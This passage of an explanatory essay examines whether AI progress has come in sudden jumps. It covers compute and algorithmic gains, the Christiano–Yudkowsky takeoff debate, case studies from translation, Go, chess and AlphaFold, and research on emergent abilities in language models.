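- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the leading models. It grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier, while methods shared across the field saved a factor of only 7.5. For small models, by contrast, better methods mattered a great deal.
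- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on each combination of seven published designs and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest text saved a factor of 12.0 in compute, and the newest design 3.7. Together they saved about 15, not the 44 that multiplication would give.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the existing estimates and guesses that better methods and data together reduce the compute needed tenfold each year. Its 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

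Patel and Han's results support Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call better algorithms is really better data. But Patel and Han caution against dismissing new designs, whose main value may have been to make large amounts of compute usable. Large networks can fail during training or run out of memory, and many design changes address these problems. AlexNet's rectified units and its split across two graphics cards are early examples.

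Several estimates of yearly progress happen to be similar, which makes them look more reliable than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes three with halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure different things, because two concern the cost of training a model and one the cost of running it. The studies agree only that inputs and ideas both mattered. The exact share due to each depends on the task, the scale and the starting point.

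### Two arguments about sudden progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. If many people want the technology, somebody will usually build the worse version first, and the last step will be small. On this view, a jump needs special circumstances. One is that so few people work on a goal that nobody has built the worse version. Another is a sudden rise in investment, which lets a project skip intermediate sizes. Sevilla and colleagues see a possible example of such a rise in late 2015, when large companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others used.

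AI Impacts gives a reason to expect smooth progress even where a small technical gain makes a product far more useful. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then accept almost a hundred times the cost to reach that speed, so the first such gun will be extremely expensive. Bullet speed may jump, but what buyers get for their money will hardly change. The group calls this argument theoretical and does not know how well the facts support it.

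Software for planning and scheduling problems fits Christiano's expectation well. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 real problems on which commercial programs, run on the same hardware, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. Customers paid for speed throughout, and each release improved on the last. The trend is smooth partly because it averages over so many problems, and individual problems may well have seen jumps.

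Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the opposite. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually through many inventions that build on one another. Yudkowsky holds that some ideas do almost nothing until all their parts are in place. For example, a pile of uranium just below the critical size cannot sustain a chain reaction, and half of a word processor does not work as a word processor.

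The strongest form of this argument holds even if researchers are competent and have enough money. People who have built most of such an invention have nothing impressive to show, so neither they nor their funders can tell how close they are. A crowded, well-funded field can therefore miss the combination for years. This also makes neglect hard to recognize until after a jump. If every jump counts as proof of earlier neglect, Christiano's argument rules out very little.

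Christiano's side can reply that incomplete combinations usually work to some extent. Early cars, aircraft and computer programs were poor, but they worked well enough to attract people who improved them. The uranium pile has a threshold set by physics, but we would need a specific reason to think that a given piece of software has one too.

Speech recognition fits Christiano's argument closely. Several large laboratories competed in the field, and deep networks improved in public for about two years before they matched strong older systems and then modestly outperformed them.

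Image recognition is a harder case for this argument. Many people worked on computer vision, so the goal was not neglected. Christiano's argument has to rely on the neglect of one method and a contest that, in 2012, was two years old and had only six teams. There were worse versions of AlexNet, though. The Lugano group's networks shared several of its techniques and had already made similar gains on smaller images.

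Yudkowsky's argument fits AlexNet, whose parts depended on one another. The techniques that made such a large network trainable were of little use without those that kept it from memorising its examples. In speech recognition, a network with one hidden layer and no neighbouring slices of audio did worse than the old method, so a researcher who stopped there could easily have given up. But the threshold was not sharp, because no part whose effect was measured accounted for more than a fraction of AlexNet's lead.

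On balance, the record of 2011 and 2012 supports Christiano's view, because weaker forerunners existed in both fields. Yudkowsky better explains why so many specialists were surprised, since the forerunners did not make clear how close the field was to success on large photographs.

### Investment and neglect since 2012

The conditions that made AlexNet possible are much rarer now. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that staff at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that spending on compute has grown 3.7-fold a year. With so many people looking for improvements, a method that wins by ten points after a week of training on two graphics cards is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

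Fast growth in compute also means that a sudden increase puts a project fewer years ahead of the trend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A project that suddenly used 100 times as much as its predecessors would therefore be less than three years ahead, compared with almost 12 years at the pace before 2010. Such an increase would also be far harder to pay for now, because the largest projects already cost so much.

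These figures suggest that a jump from neglected hardware or money is less likely, but they are weaker evidence against a jump from neglected ideas. Most of the investment goes into one family of models, and other approaches could be as unfashionable now as neural networks were in 2010. Even within the dominant approach, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom, after allowing for release date and developer.

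Gundlach and colleagues point to a kind of neglect that more funding does not easily prevent. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than its rivals. Karpathy found that a miniature Transformer for images performed poorly with the compute of the 1989 network, although Transformers later became some of the best image models. Laboratories can now afford much larger tests than in 2012, but they can't try every idea at full size. When developers scale up such a method step by step, its benefits appear as a faster trend. If a laboratory went straight from a small test to its largest model, it would get most of the benefit in a single release, and outsiders would see a jump.

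## Whether deep learning produced jumps in other tasks

After speech and images, deep learning spread to translation, language tests, board games and protein structure. Neural programs took the lead in all of them, but where the size of the first gain can be estimated, it usually equalled only a few years of earlier progress. The clearest jump came in 2020, when DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any rival.

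In January 2017, Constantin, who publishes as srconstantin, reviewed the evidence task by task and found jumps in image and speech recognition, but none in strategy games or language processing. She could not tell whether there had been jumps in translation or arcade games. She guessed that deep learning might work best on sensory data such as pictures and sounds, rather than on symbols such as words, because convolutional networks seemed to her to imitate the parts of the brain that process the senses.

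### Machine translation

Until about 2015, most leading translation programs were phrase-based. They learned translations of short phrases from translated documents, combined them into many candidate translations of a sentence, and used a language model to help choose the most fluent one. In a neural program, a single network takes in the whole sentence and then produces the translation word by word.

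Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how much of the program's wording also occurs in a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the program's single words that match the human version, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short. Suppose the human version is "the meeting starts at nine tomorrow" and the program produces "tomorrow the meeting begins at nine". Five of its six words and two of its five pairs match, but none of its three-word sequences do, so this good translation scores zero on its own. BLEU is therefore only useful as an average over a long text.

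Constantin collected the best BLEU scores from OpenMT, a translation contest run by NIST. They were 0.48 in 2008 and 0.40 in 2012 for Arabic to English, and 0.30 and 0.32 in the same years for Chinese to English. Google's 2016 neural system scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. She saw no improvement in these numbers and doubted that neural networks raised BLEU scores at all, though she said BLEU might be a poor measure of translation quality.

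The question cannot be answered from these numbers, because they come from different texts and languages. The score for translation from Arabic fell by a sixth in four years, but the translations did not get that much worse. The 2012 texts were probably harder, or their human translators chose less predictable words. The scores also depend on the number of human translations. OpenMT compared each sentence with four, which gives a phrase four chances to match, while the texts Google used had only one.

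Google's neural system scored 9% higher for French and 27% higher for German than phrase-based programs, which had scored about 0.370 and 0.207 on the same texts. WMT, a yearly translation contest, gives a fairer comparison because all teams translate the same news articles in the same year and human judges rank the results. In 2015, a neural program from Montreal was among the top-ranked entries for English to German, while older methods still led in most other directions. In 2016, the University of Edinburgh entered neural programs in eight directions, and in seven of them its program was the best or joint best of those trained only on the contest's data.

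Google also asked people to rate translations. Constantin reports that they rated the neural ones 60% to 87% better, meaning that the new program closed that share of the quality gap between Google's old program and human translators. Closing 60% of the gap amounts to 1.3 halvings of it, twice AlexNet's 0.65 halvings of the error in 2012. The comparison somewhat favors the new program, since the sentences were short and simple and the competing program was Google's own older one.

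Neural translation was therefore a clear advance over the best older programs, and it took over the WMT contest in about a year. We don't know how many years of earlier progress the advance was worth, because WMT's texts change every year and the winning scores don't form a trend to compare it with.

### Language understanding

Constantin's conclusion about language processing, which was reasonable in January 2017, rests on three tests with long records. On word analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, programs had improved roughly in a straight line until they matched the average applicant, and none of them used deep learning. In the second test, a program picks the sentence that answers a question. Scores had risen steadily apart from a sudden rise around 2006, and neural networks first appeared in 2014 and followed the same trend. In the third, a program decides whether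 one passage paraphrases another, and the leading program used an older mathematical technique.

In October 2018, Google published BERT, a network it had first trained to fill in hidden words in a huge amount of ordinary text, and then trained briefly on training examples for each test. R-CNN had used a similar method for object detection. It was trained on ImageNet's photographs before Pascal VOC's much smaller collection.

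GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tests, came out in April 2018. Six months later, BERT scored 80.5 on it, 7.7 points above the previous best, removing 28% of the remaining errors. OpenAI's first GPT model, which was also initially trained on ordinary text, had already raised the record in June. A few months of results are too little to establish a yearly pace, so it is unclear whether BERT's gain was a jump.

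SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, has a slightly longer record. A program reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer a question, and its score measures how much they overlap with the answers people marked. The first baseline scored 51%. By the autumn of 2018 the best program had reached 91.7%, and BERT raised this to 93.2%. That gain equalled about one month of progress at the average pace since 2016, or three months if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate. Neural networks had been driving rapid progress on SQuAD from early on, so BERT continued a trend that was already steep. The same model can look like a breakthrough or an ordinary advance, depending on the benchmark.

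BERT still needed separate training for each test. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could often manage with a few examples typed in with the question. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) called it impressive that one model could come close to the best results this way, since most earlier models had been built for a single task. The report predicted new benchmarks for this skill, and warned that some abilities, such as generating a website from a description, would be hard even to define. There was no earlier trend to compare this breadth with. One expert quoted in the AI Index thought recent progress in generating text had suddenly made formerly difficult datasets useless.

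### Go

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs relied on tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game and spends more time on moves that have turned out well. In AlphaGo, DeepMind added two neural networks. The policy network suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the others, and the value network estimates who is winning. AlphaGo learned first from people's games on an online server and then by playing against itself.

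In formal games, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. The president of the British Go Association called this a "large, sudden jump in strength", according to Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). Brundage thought the jump was smaller than it looked.

Players of Go and chess measure strength in Elo points. The ratio of two players' expected scores depends on the difference d between their ratings:

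expected score of the stronger player ÷ expected score of the weaker = 10^(d ÷ 400)

A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player collects ten points for every one the opponent gets.

The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested ran on 48 processors and one graphics card. Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than Zen's newest version. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics cards. Ratings rose from about 2,200 for the weakest version to well over 3,000 for the strongest, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 processors. The only one he knew to use graphics cards, Facebook's, ran on up to 64 of them but only eight processors.

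AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's program had one or two. Comparing full-size AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore measures differences in money and effort as well as method. Rival programs were already improving by using neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two to three ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached an even higher rank.

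Some of these points are evidence against a sudden jump but not against deep learning's contribution. If the rivals' recent gains also came from neural networks, deep learning had already begun to change Go, and AlphaGo took that change further. Brundage also notes that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without its tree search, which is hard to explain by hardware alone. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. Running on a single machine, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hardware probably explains much of AlphaGo's initial lead but much less of the strength the method eventually reached.

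In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and expected them to surpass the best human players in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, so AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early compared with the trend just before it, but roughly on time compared with the longer trend. Telephone speech recognition had probably caught up after a slow stretch in much the same way.

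### Chess and arcade games

Progress in chess is much better documented. A Swedish association has rated chess programs for decades, using thousands of games played on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The only notable jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008 and had nothing to do with deep learning.

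In chess, neural networks started well behind conventional programs. Constantin mentions Giraffe, a 2015 chess program that used deep learning and had a rating of 2,412, about the level programs had reached in the late 1990s. Then, in December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had taught itself chess and beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a score of 64 points to 36, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points under the Elo formula. Chess programs had gained about 40 points a year over several decades, so the lead equalled two and a half years of progress. But the version of Stockfish was a year old, which reduces the jump to about a year and a half. Critics also objected that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings.

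Three years later, Stockfish adopted a small neural network that judged positions and was fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. In its developers' tests, this added somewhat less than 100 points, or about two years of progress. The Swedish record that AI Impacts used ends too early to include this gain, but a gain of this size would not have come near the ten-year threshold.

The strength of neural chess programs also depends on the computer. hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that better conventional software had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100, saving ten years. Stockfish on a home computer from 1994 would match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Neural chess programs lose more of their strength on slow machines, so they might have produced no jump on the hardware of the 1990s.

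For arcade games, there is no earlier trend. DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen, and researchers scored them on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional tester is 100%:

score = (program's points − points from random play) ÷ (tester's points − points from random play)

Programs were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their average score over the games was about 600% of human level, according to Brundage. This was fast progress, but Constantin knew of no results from before deep learning to compare it with, so we can't tell whether deep learning caused a jump here.

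### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate it from the order of the amino acids. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked teams to do this for proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. The usual score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their correct position. Random shapes score 20 to 30, a score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right, and a score of about 90 means that the prediction is as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

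Progress was slow for a long time. The best median score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, then stagnated, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*.

If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so a program can infer which pairs are in contact by comparing the sequences of many related proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that for many years only about 20% of the predicted contacts were correct. The figure reached 47% in 2016, almost double the result of the previous contest. This was one of the largest improvements on any measure in CASP's history, and it came mainly from better statistical methods. Deep networks then raised the share of correct predictions to 70% in 2018, with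 several teams at a similar level.

DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018. Its first AlphaFold estimated the probability of each possible distance between every pair of amino acids. It combined these estimates into a function that was lower the better the chain's shape fitted them, then adjusted the shape until the function reached a low point. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed himself, put the advance at about 1.8 times the usual progress from one contest to the next. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, or a jump of 1.6 years. The runner-up had improved by almost exactly the usual amount. AlQuraishi based his "usual" pace on 2012 to 2016, when the field was already improving again after ten flat years, and he warned readers not to rely on it too heavily. He also noted that the advance from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large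 in points but had received little press coverage.

AlphaFold 2, in 2020, worked from the related sequences themselves instead of reducing them to statistics about pairs, as the earlier program had. As its prediction of the protein's structure improved, it repeatedly returned to the sequences and selected which to use. It produced the three-dimensional shape directly. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) gives its median score as 92.4 over all proteins and 87.0 on the hardest ones. The best scores on the hardest proteins had been around 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018, according to AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

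The size of the 2020 jump depends almost entirely on which earlier trend it is compared with. The calculations below take the 2018 score on the hardest proteins as 60.

| Earlier trend | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Hardest proteins, 2016 to 2018 | 0.7 years |
| Hardest proteins, at the usual pace before AlphaFold | 2.9 years |
| Hardest proteins, 2016 to 2018, on log error | 3.5 years |
| All proteins, 1994 to 2018 | roughly 20 to 30 years |

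The usual pace in the second row, about 5.6 points a year, is the 20 points gained from 2016 to 2018 divided by AlQuraishi's factor of 1.8 and then by two years. The last row is a range because the overall median for 2018 is known only roughly.

The first row makes the advance look small mainly because it counts the first AlphaFold as ordinary progress. It also couldn't show a large jump, since at ten points a year even a perfect program would have been only two years early. The last row makes the advance look too large because it averages over the long plateau, which the field had already left. AlQuraishi's expectation lies in between. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalls that in 2018 he did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, so for him the result came seven or eight years early.

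Comparing AlphaFold 2 with other teams in the same year avoids having to choose a trend. A review, *Protein Structure Prediction*, scored several programs on the 2020 proteins using another measure of similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91, and the next best team 0.74. Its shortfall from a perfect score was therefore 65% smaller than the runner-up's, while AlexNet had made 37% fewer errors than its runner-up in 2012. On the hardest proteins, the scores were 0.84 and 0.61. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in the next *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* paper, found that any other team did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four of 96 targets.

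Many people called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of protein research. AlQuraishi rejects the comparison because AlexNet's 2012 result on ImageNet was a much smaller advance. He thinks AlphaFold 2 was more like reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012. He considers the closest equivalent to AlexNet to be a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu's group, which first showed that deep learning could make a real difference to protein structure prediction.

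Money and hardware explain less here than in Go. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on publicly available protein structures for a few weeks, using the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics cards, a modest amount by the standards of large models. The team did have advantages in staff and in how quickly it could try out ideas. AlQuraishi had credited about half of the 2018 gain to simple new ideas and half to engineering. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that other teams had overtaken the first AlphaFold by 2020, so DeepMind's 2018 lead had lasted less than two years.

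The accuracy of predictions for single proteins jumped in 2020, leaving little room for improvement, since about two thirds of the predictions were already as good as measurements. The next large gain came in predicting how several proteins fit together. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, the success rate rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, largely because teams built a version of AlphaFold 2 into their own programs. But in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Couteiral argues that AlphaFold 2, unlike the transistor, did not open a period of ever larger advances. Five years after its publication, he still considers it the most important advance in computational biology this century.

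### Verdicts and the guess about sensory data

| Task | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2015–2016 | Neural and older programs on the same texts | Clear gain, size in years unknown |
| Language tests, 2018 | BERT and the previous best on the same tests | Large gain on GLUE, but too short a record; no jump on SQuAD |
| Go, 2015–2016 | AlphaGo and earlier programs, mostly on far less hardware | Perhaps a few years early, but on time for the trend of 2011 |
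| Arcade games, from 2013 | No results from before deep learning | No verdict possible |
| Chess, 2017 and 2020 | Neural programs and the long-run rise in ratings | One to two years each |
| Protein structure, 2018 | AlphaFold and the usual progress per contest | 1.6 years |
| Protein structure, 2020 | AlphaFold 2, its rivals and earlier contests | Very large lead over rivals; from under one to about 30 years |

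The largest entry in the table does not involve sensory data, which counts against Constantin's guess. A weaker version of the guess holds for the early years. Researchers had designed convolutional networks for images, and some of the first successes on other tasks came from problems that they could present as images. A Go board, for example, is a grid of 19 by 19 points. In 2018, the protein teams arranged the contacts between amino acids in a square table, which the networks treated as an image, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

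The direction of influence then reversed. The Transformer was originally designed for translation. In 2021, Percy Liang of Stanford University said in the AI Index that language research, which had taken up deep learning later than vision, now seemed to be driving progress in vision too. Chemists wrote reactions as text and used Transformers to "translate" the ingredients into the product. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, the Transformer's central mechanism.

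The stronger form of the guess, that deep learning would struggle with the concepts and symbols of the "higher intellect", has since proved wrong. Language models write computer programs and contribute to research mathematics. If anything, their weak spot by 2026 was sensory, since most of their mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*, the 2026 benchmark of questions that are easy for people, came from misreading pictures.

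The supply of labelled examples may better explain Constantin's pattern. By 2012, speech and image researchers had large labelled collections, while many language tests had only a few thousand questions, too few to train a large network. That shortage mattered much less once networks could learn from ordinary text first, as BERT did. On this account, progress in language came later because researchers had not yet found a way to use the plentiful text they already had.

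## Sudden rises in language-model scores as models grow

A language model's score on a task can stay near chance as the model grows, then climb steeply beyond a certain size. Researchers call this emergence. Unlike the jumps of AlexNet and AlphaFold 2, it is measured against model size or training compute instead of time. The steep rise also becomes a jump over time when a developer releases a model much larger than any before it.

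Scores rose suddenly on Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with almost twice the compute, also failed to beat chance. In 2022, Google's PaLM beat chance with 540 billion parameters and eight times GPT-3's compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) places the rise between this version of PaLM and a smaller one trained with about as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-3's developers had suspected that its design was the problem and suggested a network that reads text in both directions, but a larger network of the same basic kind as GPT-3 was enough.

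Compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a rise in scores that spans a tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months if developers release models of every size along the way, but it happens in a day if one developer skips the sizes in between.

### Smooth overall error and uneven task scores

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows as p shrinks. The average loss over a large amount of text falls smoothly as compute increases, and researchers have measured this trend across more than seven orders of magnitude.

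Scores on single tasks are much less regular. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They report the compute at which the score on each task first rose.

| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
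| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds are rough because developers train models at only a few sizes. Gopher, another DeepMind model, scored at chance on MMLU with 7 billion parameters and well above chance with 280 billion. The larger version used 43 times as much compute, and scores could have risen gradually anywhere between the two sizes.

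The thresholds also depend on more than size. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, although both were larger and were trained with more compute. Better training data may explain this.

Most of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of them by hand. They judged 67, about a third, to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly, while no model beat chance on another 45. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the results were too noisy. Emergence was relatively rare among arithmetic tasks, although some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic.

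BIG-bench's makers had proposed a number for how much a task's results look like a breakthrough:

breakthrough score = ± (highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median squared difference between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest does. Suppose five models of increasing size score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40. The typical step between neighbours is 1 and the full range is 40, so the breakthrough score is 40. If the models instead score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the typical step is 10 and the breakthrough score is 4.

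The breakthrough score depends heavily on which model sizes researchers train. If the first series also had two models between the fourth and the fifth, with scores of 15 and 28, its breakthrough score would fall from 40 to about 5.

### How a measure can create a steep rise

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these rises come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires five tokens and gives credit only if all five are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

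share of fully correct answers = (accuracy per token)⁵

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of five | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Accuracy per token rises by ten points in every row, but the first ten points add only five points to the share of fully correct answers, while the last ten add 26. The model improves steadily, and the improvement looks sudden only when an answer must be fully correct to count.

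Tests with few questions exaggerate the effect. A model with 20% accuracy per token gets one five-token answer in 3,125 fully right, so on a test of 1,000 questions it will most likely score zero and seem to have no ability. The simple formula behind this estimate assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves well.

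Multiple-choice tests have a different threshold. On a question with two options, a model gets full credit for giving the right one a probability of 51% but none for giving it 49%. A small increase in that probability across many similar questions can therefore raise the score a lot.

The researchers tested the argument on four sizes of GPT-3, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance when only fully correct answers counted.

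"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" counted which BIG-bench measures showed emergence. Judged by the breakthrough score, at most five of 39 did. In a set of examples labelled by hand, four did, and two of those accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One of the two gives credit only for an exact match with the expected text, and the other only when the right option has the highest probability. The count is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not adjust for how many tasks each measure is used on. A measure used on most of the tasks will also account for most of the emergent ones.

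In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's published outputs on tasks where its multiple-choice score had risen suddenly. The sudden rises disappeared when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports producing sudden jumps on purpose, by changing how image networks were scored. When small networks were trained to compress and rebuild pictures, their average error fell smoothly as they grew, but the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Scores also rose abruptly with size when a network had to label several handwritten characters in a row correctly.

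These experiments prove that a measure can produce a steep rise without any sudden change in the model, but not that every steep rise has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say that some steep rises may reflect real sudden changes.

### Rises that remain under smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete. On three tasks that require written answers, scores also rose suddenly under measures that give partial credit, including the translation score BLEU. This is weak evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU itself falls sharply when errors per token increase slightly.

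Wei's team made a better argument using three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, the loss on the right answer fell steadily, even among small models that were still guessing. The loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, so the steady fall may not reflect a hidden, gradual gain in ability. The two losses separated only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose at the same point.

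*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes a related objection to the Brier score, on which lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. So a Brier score can improve smoothly because a model is becoming less overconfident, without the model getting better at the task.

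Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' scores on 12 benchmarks with their loss on the training text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, two versions of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and a Chinese exam benchmark.

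For the two exam benchmarks, the researchers also measured the probability of the right answer, which has no built-in threshold. It stayed flat until the same loss and then rose. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found a threshold on MMLU using a probability-based measure. The rise on MMLU is therefore not just a result of how the test is scored. However, the loss value of 2.2 is not a general threshold, because it depends on the training text and on how the model splits words into tokens.

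Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually once the loss passes the threshold, so the curve bends rather than rising vertically. Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergence as both sharp and unpredictable, but a rise can have one property without the other. The scoring probably explains much of the sharpness. Even a gentle bend can surprise people, because the flat part of the curve before it doesn't show when the climb will start.

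Chance may make the jumps sharper. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their results on an addition task fell into two separate groups, even under a continuous measure. Developers usually train their largest model only once. If the probability of landing in the better group grows gradually with size, single runs at each size could still show a sudden change.

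In a practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, Snell and colleagues point out that people often care about all-or-nothing success. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that is 95% correct may not run. For a user, the rise from 3% to 59% fully correct answers is real, even though the model's skill with each token improved steadily. The smoother measure is still useful for predicting that rise.

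### Predicting a rise in advance

Forecasting a model's score on a task is fairly easy once smaller models do better than chance, but difficult when every existing model is still at chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. The average result followed a smooth curve, although on some individual problems larger models did worse before they did better.

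Snell and colleagues approach it by fine-tuning, the brief extra training on a task's own examples that BERT also received. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt. The more fine-tuning examples it gets, the earlier the rise comes. The researchers describe this with two equations:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

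E = k × (log D)ᵃ + C

E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the equations to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved throughout its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts came close to the true threshold on all four benchmarks. The researchers then removed the later saved versions to see how early the method still worked. It could forecast across a 4.3-fold increase in compute on MMLU, 3.9-fold on GSM8K, 2.3-fold on a grammar test and 1.9-fold on a test of common sense. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gives five to eleven months' warning.

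On a harder programming benchmark, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast. There seems to be no independent test of the method on later models.

Another approach is to pool results from many models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this for 77 models from 21 families, using common benchmarks. They found that three numbers captured about 97% of the differences in the models' scores, and that one number for general ability captured nearly 80%. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking these numbers to the score on a new task.

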